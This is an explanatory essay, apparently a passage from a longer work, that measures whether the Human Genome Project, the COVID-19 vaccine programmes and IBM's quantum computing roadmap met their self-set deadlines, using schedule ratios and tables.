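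The work was also easy to divide. Teams could sequence different chromosomes without waiting for each other, so adding centres added output almost directly. Twenty centres in six countries shared the sequencing, and Lambright reports that the five largest were to do 85% of it. From 1998 those five held a weekly conference call to exchange technical advances, although they had competed for the same grants a few months before. NIH stopped funding centres that fell behind on output or cost. Managers could reassign unfinished regions if a centre got into trouble, though Collins and colleagues say they never had to.

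This took more money than the project had in its early years. Its $2.7 billion averages about $208 million a year over the 13 fiscal years from 1991 to 2003, but Congress provided no more than $171 million in any of the first three, so the later years must have averaged more. The managers got roughly the budget they had asked for, but later than planned, when each dollar bought far more sequence.

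The public project also faced a competitor. On 10 May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome within three years for $300 million, a tenth of the public budget and four years ahead of the public date. The public project's leaders feared that Celera might sell access to the genome by subscription. Four months later they moved their completion date up to 2003 and promised a draft at about the same time as Celera's. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described this as a response to the company. BioCentury's *Genomic one-upsmanship* (1998) said the timing suggested this, but noted that the decision followed a formal review lasting a year and a half, which must have begun about a year before Venter's announcement.

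(Celera kept to its own timeline as well, at least for a draft. It published in February 2001, 33 months into the promised 36, a ratio of about 0.92. It had help, since the public centres released their data to everyone within 24 hours.)

Accounts of the project differ on which of these causes mattered most. Lambright, a political scientist, names five: a clear goal, a flexible organisation, political support, competition and leadership. He ranks leadership first because it brought the other four together, and says private competition sped the project up. He doesn't list technology, perhaps because he was writing for a series on how to manage government programmes. Collins and colleagues write that without new technology they would have been "nowhere near completion". They give Celera as one reason for the 1999 acceleration, but add that the heads of several large centres had been calling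 for the project to speed up since the mid-1990s. They are not neutral on this question, because they managed the public project and Celera was its rival.

Sequencing costs support Collins and colleagues' emphasis on technology. At 1990 prices, $3 billion would not have paid for the sequence, whoever led the project. Competition seems to explain the date of the draft better than the finish before 2005. By November 2002 the centres could produce more than 1.4 billion finished bases a year, enough to cover the genome in a little over two years. Even if they had only started sequencing then, they would have had a fair chance of meeting the original date with that capacity. But nobody can know whether they would have bought so many machines so soon without Celera.

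### What "finished" meant

In 2003 NHGRI defined a "finished" sequence as one with fewer than one error in 10,000 bases and with gaps only in regions that scientists could not reliably read with the technology of the time. The accuracy requirement was a proper test because the centres could check one another's work, and they did check samples of it. The rule about gaps was much weaker, because it let the project finish without sequencing whatever its tools could not read.

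The finished sequence was still far better than the draft. The draft had covered 90% of the gene-containing part of the genome (the 1998 plan had called for 90% of the whole genome) and had about 150,000 gaps. The finished version covered 99% of that part, with fewer than 400 gaps. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the 1988 planning committee, recalled that its members were not sure 99.9% accuracy was possible. The project achieved 99.99%, which means about 300,000 errors in three billion bases instead of three million.

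But 99% of the gene-containing part is only about 92% of the whole genome. Much of the rest consists of the same short sequences repeated over and over. Machines of the time read DNA in short pieces, and a computer then joined pieces whose ends overlapped. In a long repeat, hundreds of pieces look alike, so the computer cannot tell where each belongs or how many there are. Later machines could read much longer pieces, some of them long enough to span a repeat and reach the distinctive sequence on either side. In 2022 a group of researchers, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, announced the first gapless human sequence, as The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* recounts. (Telomeres are the ends of chromosomes.)

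Whether the builders beat their date therefore depends on the milestone:

| Milestone | First announced | First date | Reached | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working draft | September 1998 | End of 2001 | June 2000 | 0.54 |
| Sequence finished by the 2003 definition | February 1990 | End of 2005 | April 2003 | 0.83 |
| Complete sequence, without gaps | February 1990 | End of 2005 | 2022 | about 2.0 |

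The goal in the 1990 plan was "the complete sequence of human DNA", which, taken literally, the project did not deliver in 2003 or by its 2005 date. It still succeeded by the standard that mattered most to its funders, who wanted a reference that biologists could use to find genes. By 2003 biologists had nearly all of that reference, more than two years early. Medical treatments took longer, but they were never among the project's immediate objectives.

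### The $1,000 genome

On the day it declared the project complete, NHGRI called for technology that could sequence any person's genome for less than $1,000. This would be a far larger advance than any the project had made. At 9 cents a base, sequencing three billion bases cost $270 million, 270,000 times the target. Part of the reduction was easier than it sounds, because scientists reading a second person's DNA can match the pieces to the existing sequence instead of assembling them from scratch.

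The 2003 announcement gave no year for the $1,000 genome, so it has no schedule ratio. It also did not specify which costs the $1,000 covered. When NIH and DOE put the cost of sequencing at $2 to $5 a base in 1990, they said this included preparing the DNA, salaries and overheads. A company that leaves out the cost of staff, the machine or data interpretation can announce a $1,000 genome long before a hospital can buy one for that amount.

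## Did the makers of COVID-19 vaccines beat their own dates?

The companies that began work on COVID-19 vaccines in early 2020 gave dates only months away. In Iwasaki, Krause and colleagues' *10 Questions and 4 experts on Corona*, the scientist Rino Rappuoli said vaccines usually take 15 to 20 years to develop and noted that the Ebola vaccine had taken five. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, on 11 December 2020, and Moderna's a week later. Both authorisations came less than a year after scientists had read the virus's genetic code.

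The US government was also a builder. In May 2020 its health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed, a programme that eventually backed six vaccines by paying for trials, factories or finished doses. Officials and companies did much better on their promises about when a regulator would authorise a vaccine than on their promises about how many doses there would be.

### When the first vaccine would arrive

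The usual estimate for a vaccine in early 2020 was 12 to 18 months, which *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020) attributes to experts in general. Moderna told investors in March that a vaccine on general sale was at least 12 to 18 months away, but that some people, possibly health workers, might get one for emergency use in the autumn. Anthony Fauci, whose government institute was developing the vaccine with Moderna, gave a vaguer estimate on 12 May, when *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* reports that he was cautiously optimistic about an effective vaccine within one or two years.

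The announcement of Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, quoted in KFF's *President Trump Discusses U.S. Efforts To Develop COVID-19 Vaccine*, set the aim of having "substantial quantities" of vaccine available for Americans by January 2021. Six days later the US health department (HHS) announced a deal with AstraZeneca, which was making a vaccine designed at Oxford University. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gives October 2020 as the earliest date for the first American doses of that vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech started their large trial on 27 July and said they might apply for authorisation as early as October.

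| Who | Stated | Date given | What happened | Schedule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in general | Early 2020 | 12 to 18 months | First US authorisation, 11 December 2020 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Moderna | March 2020 | Emergency use for some people in autumn 2020 | Authorised 18 December 2020 | 1.0 |
| Fauci | 12 May 2020 | One or two years | First US authorisation, 11 December 2020 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
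| Operation Warp Speed | 15 May 2020 | By January 2021 | First US authorisation, 11 December 2020 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| AstraZeneca and HHS | 21 May 2020 | First US doses as early as October 2020 | No US authorisation | None |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 27 July 2020 | Apply as early as October 2020 | Applied 20 November 2020 | 1.2 |

(The 12 to 18 months run from January 2020, when research began. "By January" could mean the first or the last day of the month, so Operation Warp Speed has two ratios. Autumn ends on 21 December, and the Pfizer row counts to the end of October.)

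The vaccines arrived earlier than the general estimates and the government's date, but not earlier than their two makers' own dates. Moderna barely met its autumn date, and Pfizer applied about three weeks late. Pfizer's date left almost no room for delay. Volunteers needed two injections three weeks apart, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that the safety data covered a median of two months of follow-up after the second. Someone who had the first injection on 27 July could not complete two months of follow-up before the middle of October, and most volunteers joined later.

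"As early as" also commits a company to very little, because it describes the best case. A company that says "as early as October" and delivers in December hasn't broken a promise, though many people will have planned for October. Oxford and AstraZeneca set the most ambitious dates and missed them by the most. *Cardiovascular Complications Associated with COVID-19 and Potential Therapeutic Strategies* reports that they expected to produce 30 million doses for Britain by September 2020. AstraZeneca halted its large trial on 8 September, and Britain authorised the vaccine on 30 December, four weeks after Pfizer's.

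All of these ratios treat emergency authorisation as the milestone. A full US licence takes longer because companies normally submit at least six months of safety data on everyone in the trial. The FDA licensed Pfizer's vaccine in August 2021, and using that date would raise Operation Warp Speed's ratio from 0.8 to 1.8. But the programme had promised that Americans would be able to get a vaccine, without promising that it would be licensed, so emergency authorisation is the fairer test.

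### How many doses there would be

HHS put a number on "substantial quantities" in a fact sheet that KFF's *HHS Fact Sheet Provides Overview Of Operation Warp Speed For COVID-19 Vaccine* dates to 16 June 2020. It aimed to "deliver 300 million doses" by January 2021, but FDAnews' *Administration Pledges 300 Million Vaccine Doses Through Operation Warp Speed* reported that officials stressed they could not guarantee any vaccine by then.

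HHS later changed the wording. The December edition of its *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* keeps the June goal of 300 million doses, but "with the initial doses available by January 2021", so the date now applies only to the first doses and the rest have no date. HHS's earlier distribution plan, *From the Factory to the Frontlines*, already had deliveries "beginning January 2021". The programme was early by the later wording, because Americans got their first injections on 14 December, but it failed by the June wording, because companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January, or 21% of the target. GAO used the softer wording in its February 2021 audit and still found that the programme had not met its production goal.

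The shortfall looks smaller when measured in time. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) counts 226 million doses by 29 March, and an average of 24 million a week over the previous five weeks. At that rate the total would have passed 300 million around 20 April:

schedule ratio = 308 days / 229 days ≈ 1.35

(This counts from 16 June to the end of January. Counting to 1 January gives 1.55.) The programme was almost four fifths short of its target number on the target date, but output was growing so fast that it reached that number less than three months late. Moore's first forecast had missed in the same way.

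Officials also set shorter-term targets for the end of 2020. Talking Points Memo's *Operation Warp Speed Set To Miss Initial COVID Vaccine Distribution Goal* reports that Alex Azar, the health secretary, said in November that 40 million doses would be available by the end of December, enough for about 20 million people. On 4 December the head of the FDA told Reuters that vaccinating 20 million people by then was realistic, according to Daily Times' *U.S. vaccinations in 2020 fall far short of target*. Officials then lowered the goal to 20 million doses distributed, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group. The rollout fell short of all three targets, with 12.4 million doses distributed and 2.8 million people injected by 30 December, according to GAO's *Vaccine distribution, supply chain, testing still present challenges federal pandemic response*.

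| Target | Date set | Result | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million doses delivered by January 2021 | June 2020 | 63.7 million released by 31 January | 21% |
| 40 million doses available by the end of 2020 | November 2020 | 12.4 million distributed by 30 December | 31% |
| 20 million people vaccinated by the end of 2020 | November 2020 | 2.8 million by 30 December | 14% |
| 20 million doses distributed by the end of 2020 | December 2020 | About 14 million, by officials' own count | 70% |
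| 200 million doses from Pfizer and Moderna by 31 March 2021 | By January 2021 | 226 million by 29 March, including Janssen's | Probably met |

(The 31% may be a little harsh, because some available doses could have been in storage.)

Pfizer and BioNTech also cut their target for worldwide supply by the end of 2020, from up to 100 million doses in July to 50 million in November. Pfizer and Moderna's first US contracts required a combined 200 million doses by the end of March 2021. GAO's count of 226 million includes some from Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, so Pfizer and Moderna met the date unless Janssen supplied more than 26 million.

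GAO's audits give several reasons why doses lagged. Most of the world's vaccine factories were already making other products when the pandemic began. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Too few sites could put finished vaccine into vials. Some plants were short of trained staff, and officials asked for 16 military personnel to do quality control at two of them. One company told GAO that vaccine production generally has to build up gradually. From December to mid-February, companies released an average of 8 million doses a week, a third of the later rate.

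The programme also had no usable doses from half of its suppliers by April 2021. The FDA had not authorised the vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi, and Sanofi had not begun its large trial. AstraZeneca's agreement alone was for at least 300 million doses, the same number as the national target.

Administering the doses was a separate problem. Patients had received fewer than a quarter of the doses distributed by 30 December, and health officials told GAO that states often did not know how many doses they would receive or when. The people who promised to vaccinate 20 million people depended on hospitals, pharmacies and state governments that they did not control.

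Officials moved their dates earlier once production was under way. In the Department of Defense's December 2020 announcement of a second Pfizer order, Health Secretary Alex Azar said he expected enough vaccine by June 2021 for every American who wanted it. As of April 2021, companies were due to supply enough for 287 million people by the end of May, more than the country's roughly 265 million adults.

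### What people outside the programme expected

Most outsiders expected a vaccine later than December 2020. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June 2020, most of them Canadian, with a median of 25 years in the field. Each expert gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones: results from a trial of at least 5,000 people, a vaccine for those at highest risk, and a vaccine for the general public. The paper concluded that the experts saw summer 2021 as the best case for the general public and thought it might take until 2022. By 27 March 2021, 91.7 million Americans had received at least one dose, and the government was preparing to offer vaccination to all adults.

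The experts also gave a median chance of 40% that the first large trial in the US or Canada would fail to show that its vaccine worked, with the middle half of answers running from 23% to 51%. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was 90% effective in early results. That success is consistent with the median forecast, which implied a 60% chance of success. The experts gave a median chance of 30% that the first widely used vaccine would need the FDA's most serious safety warning. The FDA's fact sheets for the first two vaccines carried a milder notice of a "remote chance" of a severe allergic reaction.

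In October 2020, two months before the first US authorisation, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues published a more elaborate forecast, *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*. They gave 16 experts the historical success rates for each stage of vaccine development, asked them to adjust these for COVID-19, and then ran thousands of simulations of the vaccines in progress. They estimated a 50% chance of an approved vaccine by the end of April 2021 and 85% by the end of that year. They counted conditional approvals but not emergency authorisations, such as those the FDA issued in December 2020. The European Union gave Pfizer's vaccine a conditional approval on 21 December 2020, four months before their 50% date.

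McDonnell and colleagues' forecast for manufacturing was less accurate. They thought it would probably take more than a year after approval to make enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff, or about 100 million doses at two each. Companies released more than twice that many in the United States alone within 16 weeks of the first authorisation there. American officials were too optimistic about doses, while these independent modellers were much too pessimistic. The modellers had set out to correct for the bias of governments and companies, which have "strong incentives to show they are making progress", but the governments and companies were closer on the date of the first vaccine.

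In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022) collected forecasts each month from July to September 2020 from specialists in vaccines and infectious disease and from people trained in forecasting, then averaged the probabilities. If one person gives a 20% chance of approval by some date and another gives 60%, the combined forecast is 40%. A health department can learn more from these probabilities than from a single date, because they show how likely an early or a late vaccine is.

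Larger surveys asked simpler questions. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* reports on more than 1,000 virus researchers, most of whom thought in May 2020 that a vaccine was likely within 18 months. The survey team called this "very optimistic". In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23.2% of practising doctors expected that no useful vaccine would ever exist, and 43.8% thought one would take at least 12 months. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so they are only roughly comparable, but the specialists were more optimistic, as in Tichy's surveys, and this time their forecast was correct.

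### How the work went so fast

When the vaccine makers began work in January 2020, they could draw on earlier studies of the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Scientists had already studied those viruses' spikes, the surface proteins that help them enter human cells. All six vaccines aimed to teach the immune system to recognise the new virus's spike. Pfizer's and Moderna's contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, wrapped in a particle of fat. The patient's cells follow these instructions to make the spike. A company can therefore design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic code, without growing the virus. Moderna injected its first trial volunteers on 16 March.

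Researchers had spent years preparing this method for other diseases. Rappuoli recalled that in 2013 scientists had made an RNA vaccine against a strain of influenza and immunised mice in a week. The same year, a US defence research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its method. All six companies told GAO that earlier work with their type of vaccine had helped with steps they would normally have to do from scratch. One could rely on more than ten earlier animal safety studies, so it did none specifically for COVID-19. Counting that earlier research, the vaccines took many years, and the short schedule covered only the last part of the work.

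Companies also overlapped steps they would normally do in sequence. A new vaccine usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in fewer than 100 people, phase 2 involves up to several hundred, and phase 3 enrolls thousands to test whether the vaccine prevents disease. Companies normally wait between phases, mainly to save money, because the later phases are expensive and early results might show that they are pointless. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing phase 2 results before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1, but after collecting early safety data. At least half had also begun human trials before completing some of their animal studies.

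The biggest overlap was between testing and manufacturing. Companies normally build up production only once they know that a vaccine works. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to make doses during the trials, accepting that it might have to throw the doses away. HHS described this as raising "the financial risk, but not the product risk". The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

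Pfizer was first, although the government did not fund its vaccine's development and would pay nothing under their $1.95 billion contract until the FDA had authorised the vaccine and doses arrived. The other five companies could earn payments for reaching milestones before authorisation. Pfizer still began making its first 100 million doses for the US during the trial, at its own risk. A guaranteed order was evidently enough incentive for a large company. Moderna relied much more on public money, and by December 2020 the government had promised it $4.1 billion for development, trials and doses.

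Backing six vaccines also made the date safer. Suppose each had the 40% chance of failing that Kane's experts gave the first large trial. If the six were independent, the chance of them all failing would be:

0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%

All six vaccines in Operation Warp Speed used the coronavirus's spike protein, so a flaw in that approach could have made them all fail. The program tried to reduce this shared risk by choosing three different types of vaccine, with two companies working on each.

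Finally, the trials went faster because COVID-19 was so common. A phase 3 trial gives half of its volunteers the vaccine and the other half a placebo, then waits until enough people have caught the disease to compare the groups. Americans had reported more than 26 million infections by early February 2021, or about 8% of the population in roughly a year. At that average rate, a placebo group of 15,000 would have about 100 cases a month. An equally large group given a vaccine that is 95% effective would have about five, and the difference would be obvious. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the same evidence would have taken ten months to collect.

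### How much of it was luck

The vaccine makers could plan overlapping trials and early manufacturing, but they could not control how easy the virus would be to vaccinate against. Nobody knew in May 2020 that immunity to the spike protein would prevent about 95% of illness. American officials were also hopeful about an HIV vaccine in 1984, but none exists more than forty years later.

Pfizer and Moderna were lucky with the timing of their trials. Both began their large trials on 27 July 2020, so they had volunteers in place when cases surged that autumn. If lockdowns had suppressed the virus, the companies would have had to wait longer for enough infections, however much money they had.

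Pfizer and Moderna also avoided the interruptions that hit their competitors. AstraZeneca halted its large trial in September 2020, and Johnson & Johnson halted its own in October. Companies stop a trial when a volunteer falls ill in a way that might be connected to the vaccine, and with tens of thousands of volunteers, some will fall ill by chance. Moderna's authorisation came two weeks before January, so a month's pause would have pushed it past even the generous reading of its autumn date.

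The government was also lucky that the newest technology worked. No regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine for people, and Rappuoli warned in April 2020 that the method was not yet mature. The most established of the three types, purified protein vaccines, already protected people against hepatitis B and tetanus. Novavax and Sanofi used this type, and neither had an authorised vaccine in the US by April 2021. If the government had backed only proven methods, it would have missed its date. It could not have known this beforehand, but it did not need to, because it had paid for both new and proven methods.

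## Has IBM kept to its quantum computing roadmap?

IBM has published dated plans for its quantum computers since 2020, with a target for almost every year. These plans cover only IBM's machines, unlike the chip industry's shared roadmaps, so IBM cannot meet a date through a competitor's work.

A quantum computer works with qubits. Unlike an ordinary bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a combination of the two until someone measures it and gets one or the other. A physical qubit is a device that holds one such state. IBM's are superconducting circuits cooled almost to absolute zero. A gate is an operation on one or two qubits, and a quantum circuit is a sequence of gates. Physical qubits often have errors, so engineers want to group several into a logical qubit, which holds one qubit's worth of information and lets them detect errors by comparing the physical qubits with each other.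 A fault-tolerant computer corrects errors in this way as it runs. Quantum advantage means that a quantum computer does something that ordinary, or classical, computers cannot practically match.

### From counting qubits to counting gates

In its 2020 roadmap, IBM planned chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. IBM built chips of all three sizes, and its reputation for keeping to its roadmap is based largely on them.

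A qubit count is easy to check, but it says little about what a chip can do, because a single faulty gate can ruin a calculation. When Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, simulated the noise in an IBM processor, they assumed that 0.18% of two-qubit gates go wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting through 5,000 gates without an error is

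0.9982⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

or about one run in 8,000. Putting more qubits on the chip does nothing to improve these odds. By 2025 IBM was announcing how many gates its machines would run, as well as how many qubits they would have. IBM's *Quantum roadmap* (2025) sets out these targets:

| Year | Machine for customers | Step towards fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nighthawk: 5,000 gates on 120 qubits | Loon, a chip to test components |
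| 2026 | Nighthawk: 7,500 gates on up to three linked chips (360 qubits) | Kookaburra, a single module that stores and processes protected information |
| 2027 | Nighthawk: 10,000 gates on up to nine linked chips (1,080 qubits) | Cockatoo, two linked modules |
| 2029 | Starling: 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits | |
| 2033 or later | Blue Jay: 1 billion gates on up to 2,000 logical qubits | |

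Starling's 200 qubits are logical qubits, each made of many physical ones, so the drop from 1,080 is not a step back. Until Starling is available, IBM's customers rely on error mitigation, in which software runs a circuit many times and uses the noisy results to estimate what a perfect machine would have given. The number of runs needed rises rapidly as circuits grow, so mitigation could not take IBM to 100 million gates.

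When IBM (2025) released the roadmap that June, it argued that older error-correcting codes would need an unfeasible number of physical qubits. It chose a newer family, qLDPC codes, which it says cut the overhead by about 90%. It also decided to link many chips instead of building ever larger ones. CNews' *Впервые достигнута 99% точность передачи между двумя квантовыми процессорами* (2026) attributes this decision to the heat and interference that come with more qubits on one chip.

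These are good engineering reasons, and a bigger chip with the same error rate would have been a poor use of IBM's money. But changing the measure of progress also made IBM's record harder to follow. Nobody can say whether 7,500 gates on 120 qubits is ahead of or behind the pace IBM set in 2020, because the roadmap from that year used a different measure.

### The targets for 2025 and 2026

IBM met its main hardware targets for 2025. That November it announced two chips, Loon and Nighthawk, and a decoder, the classical system that uses a logical qubit's internal checks to work out which parts have gone wrong. IBM said the decoder was a year ahead of schedule. The chips were fairly safe promises, since IBM must have been well advanced with both when it published the roadmap in June. The decoder is more impressive, but the more important test will be whether it can correct errors in a working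 module.

The record for 2026 is more mixed:

| Target for 2026 | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7,500 gates | Reached in September |
| Up to three linked 120-qubit chips for customers | One 120-qubit chip for customers, and two linked in the laboratory |
| First examples of quantum advantage | Three claims in July, one of them since weakened |
| Kookaburra | No demonstration has come to light |

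The new version of Nighthawk, r2, runs more than 7,500 gates on 120 qubits. IBM introduced it about 15 months after releasing the roadmap, which had allowed nearly 19, so the schedule ratio is about 0.8 counted from that edition. However, the roadmap had promised the 7,500 gates on a machine with up to three chips and 360 qubits. Since "up to three" can mean one, IBM has not strictly broken its promise, but a customer who had planned to use 200 or 300 qubits in 2026 still cannot do so.

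IBM has linked two Nighthawk chips in the laboratory. CNews reports that engineers joined them with four L-couplers, superconducting links that each include a cable about 80 cm long, and moved quantum states from one chip to the other with an average accuracy of 99%. That is the figure in the headline of Nield (2026), in *Success! IBM Hits 99% Accuracy Transferring Quantum Information Between Chips*. To compute across two chips, though, IBM also needs gates that act on a qubit from each, and these had an average fidelity of only 94.75%. (Fidelity measures how close a result is to the intended one, on a scale from 0 to 1.) If that is roughly the chance that a gate works, a circuit with 13 such gates would fail slightly more often than not:

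0.9475¹³ ≈ 0.496

IBM has also changed what it means by a linked Nighthawk. In November 2026 IBM (2026) announced Nighthawk r3, a processor with 520 qubits, and said it would join two of them in 2027 to make 1,040. The roadmap had nine chips of 120 qubits for that year. (What counts as a qubit is flexible too. IBM gives r3 a total of 2,034 physical qubits, but Dotson (2026), in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*, explains that only 520 are programmable and that the other parts support them.)

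The new design is probably better than the old one, because a machine made of two chips needs fewer of the unreliable links than one made of nine and has only 4% fewer qubits. But the change also hides a missed step, because IBM's announcement goes from 120 qubits to 520 without mentioning the 360-qubit machine planned for 2026. If the pair of r3 chips arrives in 2027, IBM will be able to say truthfully that Nighthawk passed 1,000 qubits on schedule, but anyone who followed only the name would not notice that one milestone had replaced another.

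IBM's later target dates depend more on Kookaburra than on Nighthawk. In August, after cooling two connected refrigerator modules, IBM (2026) described itself as "systematically delivering against its quantum roadmap". Diario TI's *IBM conecta dos módulos criogénicos para ampliar sus sistemas cuánticos* (2026) pointed out that the modules did not yet contain their intended processors, so the test showed neither fault tolerance nor computing between chips. IBM did not mention Kookaburra in its November announcement, and no demonstration had been reported by the end of that month, though IBM still had until the end of December. A delay would probably affect the next target, Cockatoo, because it consists of two linked Kookaburra modules.

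### Three claims of quantum advantage

IBM had also promised the first examples of quantum advantage by the end of 2026. On 30 July it announced three, with the University of Chicago and the companies Algorithmiq and Qedma. The difficulty in all three was that a classical computer able to check the answer could usually work it out as well, so people needed some other reason to trust the quantum computer.

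In the Chicago experiment, the machine ran a circuit on 70 qubits and recorded the resulting string of 70 zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task, called sampling, is to produce strings with the right frequencies. The task has no practical use, but it was supposed to be very hard for a classical computer.

Martiel and colleagues built most of the circuit from Clifford gates, which classical computers can simulate easily, so they could measure how accurately the machine ran the Clifford-only version. They then added 468 T gates, which make a circuit much harder to simulate. Extra check qubits flagged many of the errors, and the team discarded every flagged run. They placed T gates only where the gates would not trigger the checks, so the checks caught the same errors as before. The measured fidelity of the Clifford-only circuit, minus a small correction, therefore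 gave a minimum for the fidelity of the circuit with T gates.

The machine collected 2,051 usable strings in about 15 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284. IBM (2026) said that classical methods would take infeasibly long, and its research director, Jay Gambetta, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era". IBM also called the experiment one of the largest known demonstrations of error correction, though "error detection" would be more accurate because the team discarded faulty runs instead of repairing them. In a revised version of the experiment, they kept about one run in 2,600. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that this approach cannot scale indefinitely.

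Algorithmiq simulated a material with an irregular structure and tracked how information spread through it. Barron and colleagues describe the experiment in *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026). The leading classical methods gave sharply different answers to the same question. To test whether the quantum answer was more reliable, the team changed the noise in the machine and repeated the work on several IBM processors. IBM (2026) reports that the results stayed stable.

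Qedma, which makes error mitigation software, studied a magnetic material driven by regular pulses, using up to 74 qubits. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (2026) describes its method, which includes deliberately amplifying the noise and extrapolating back to estimate the noise-free result. The team first tested the method on cases that classical computers could still solve. IBM (2026) reports that at full scale, classical methods did not consistently agree with one another, even on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, while the quantum results showed a clear, long-lasting oscillation.

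When several classical methods disagree, most of them must be wrong, but the quantum answer could be wrong too. An error that Algorithmiq's changes to the noise did not affect could produce a stable but wrong result. Qedma's team also checked its results on machines from the rival company Quantinuum. These use trapped atoms instead of superconducting circuits, so they are unlikely to share all of the same faults.

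### What classical computers have done since

The following month, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) challenged the sampling claim in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They calculated the exact probability of each of the 2,051 published strings in 37.3 minutes, using 256 graphics processors (GPUs). A direct simulation of 70 qubits has to keep track of 2⁷⁰ numbers, or about 10²¹, throughout the circuit. Because IBM's qubits were arranged in a line, the researchers could work along it from one end to the other and keep only 2³⁵ numbers, about 34 billion, at a time. IBM had estimated 256 times as many. The amount of computation this method needs depends on the number of layers of gates, not the number of T gates, so the 468 T gates meant to make the problem hard did not add to it.

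Manabe and colleagues also found that the published strings were consistent with the fidelity IBM had certified. The quantum computer had therefore worked as IBM said, but the task was within reach of classical computers. Calculating the probability of known strings is easier than producing new ones, but the group estimated that a comparable sampling job would take 10.6 minutes on the same GPUs.

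Martiel's team accepted the result, added its three authors to their own paper and changed the experiment. They arranged 64 qubits in a ring, which has no end to start from, and used 314 T gates. In 14.5 minutes the machine produced 1,389 usable strings with a fidelity of at least 0.349. Manabe and colleagues judged this circuit beyond their exact methods.

In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, reproduced the new task on eight GPUs. They produced the same number of strings as IBM in about the same time (864 seconds against 870), with a much higher certified fidelity of at least 0.908. The experiment's method of verification made this possible. T gates may go only where the checks cannot detect them, and the checks cover almost everything except the last part of the circuit. As a result, 278 of the 314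 T gates were in the last ten of 73 layers. A T gate that late can affect few other qubits before the circuit ends, so it adds little to the computation needed for a simulation.

Qiu and colleagues also used the eight GPUs to sample an older 70-qubit circuit without T gates in 21 minutes. The experimenters had estimated that this would take a classical computer up to 10²⁵ seconds, or about 300 quadrillion years. Their estimate covered only the methods they knew about, so a method that nobody had tried yet could be faster.

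Within a week of Qiu's group submitting their result for the 64-qubit circuit, the experimenters posted another version with 35 T gates in the first half. Simulating it by the same method would require tables of about 2⁶¹ numbers, and the group's software can handle about 2⁴⁰. These methods still have not beaten that circuit, but its certified fidelity is only 0.162. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) concluded at the end of November that the comparison remained open.

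Better classical methods have weakened other advantage claims too. In 2019 a 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to finish a sampling task that its makers expected to take a classical computer 10,000 years. Programmers later produced better samples on classical computers in less time. The team that ran a separate physics simulation on an IBM machine first claimed a lead of a factor of about 3,000, then revised it to about 500. In August 2026, *Fast classical simulation of ‘Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models’* (2026) cut that lead to a factor of 36. New claims continue to appear, such as *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026), which relies on indirect estimates of fidelity.

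No refutation of the Algorithmiq or Qedma claims had come to light by the end of November. Algorithmiq's claim has been open to challenge for longer, because its problem was posted on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where anyone can submit a competing result, eight months before IBM's July announcement. IBM says that Algorithmiq has since run harder circuits on Nighthawk r2, and that classical methods would need about 240 times more memory to simulate them with comparable accuracy.

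IBM announced its claims less than 14 months after releasing the roadmap, which had allowed nearly 19. If an announcement is enough, the schedule ratio is about 0.7. The roadmap did not say how long an advantage had to last or who would judge it. With a stricter test, the sampling experiment in its original form would fail, and IBM's case would rest mainly on the two simulations but still be reasonable. IBM also deserves credit for publishing its circuits and results where others could try to beat them, as some quickly did.

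### Starling

The most important date on the roadmap is still untested. By 2029 IBM plans to deliver Starling, a fault-tolerant machine that can run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits. To have an even chance of completing 100 million gates without an error, a machine can afford an error rate of about

0.69 / 100,000,000 ≈ 7 in a billion

per gate. The 0.18% that Martiel and colleagues assumed is about 260,000 times higher. Their experiment reached an effective error rate of about 0.02%, but only by discarding nearly all of its runs, and a program thousands of times longer would leave almost no clean runs to keep.

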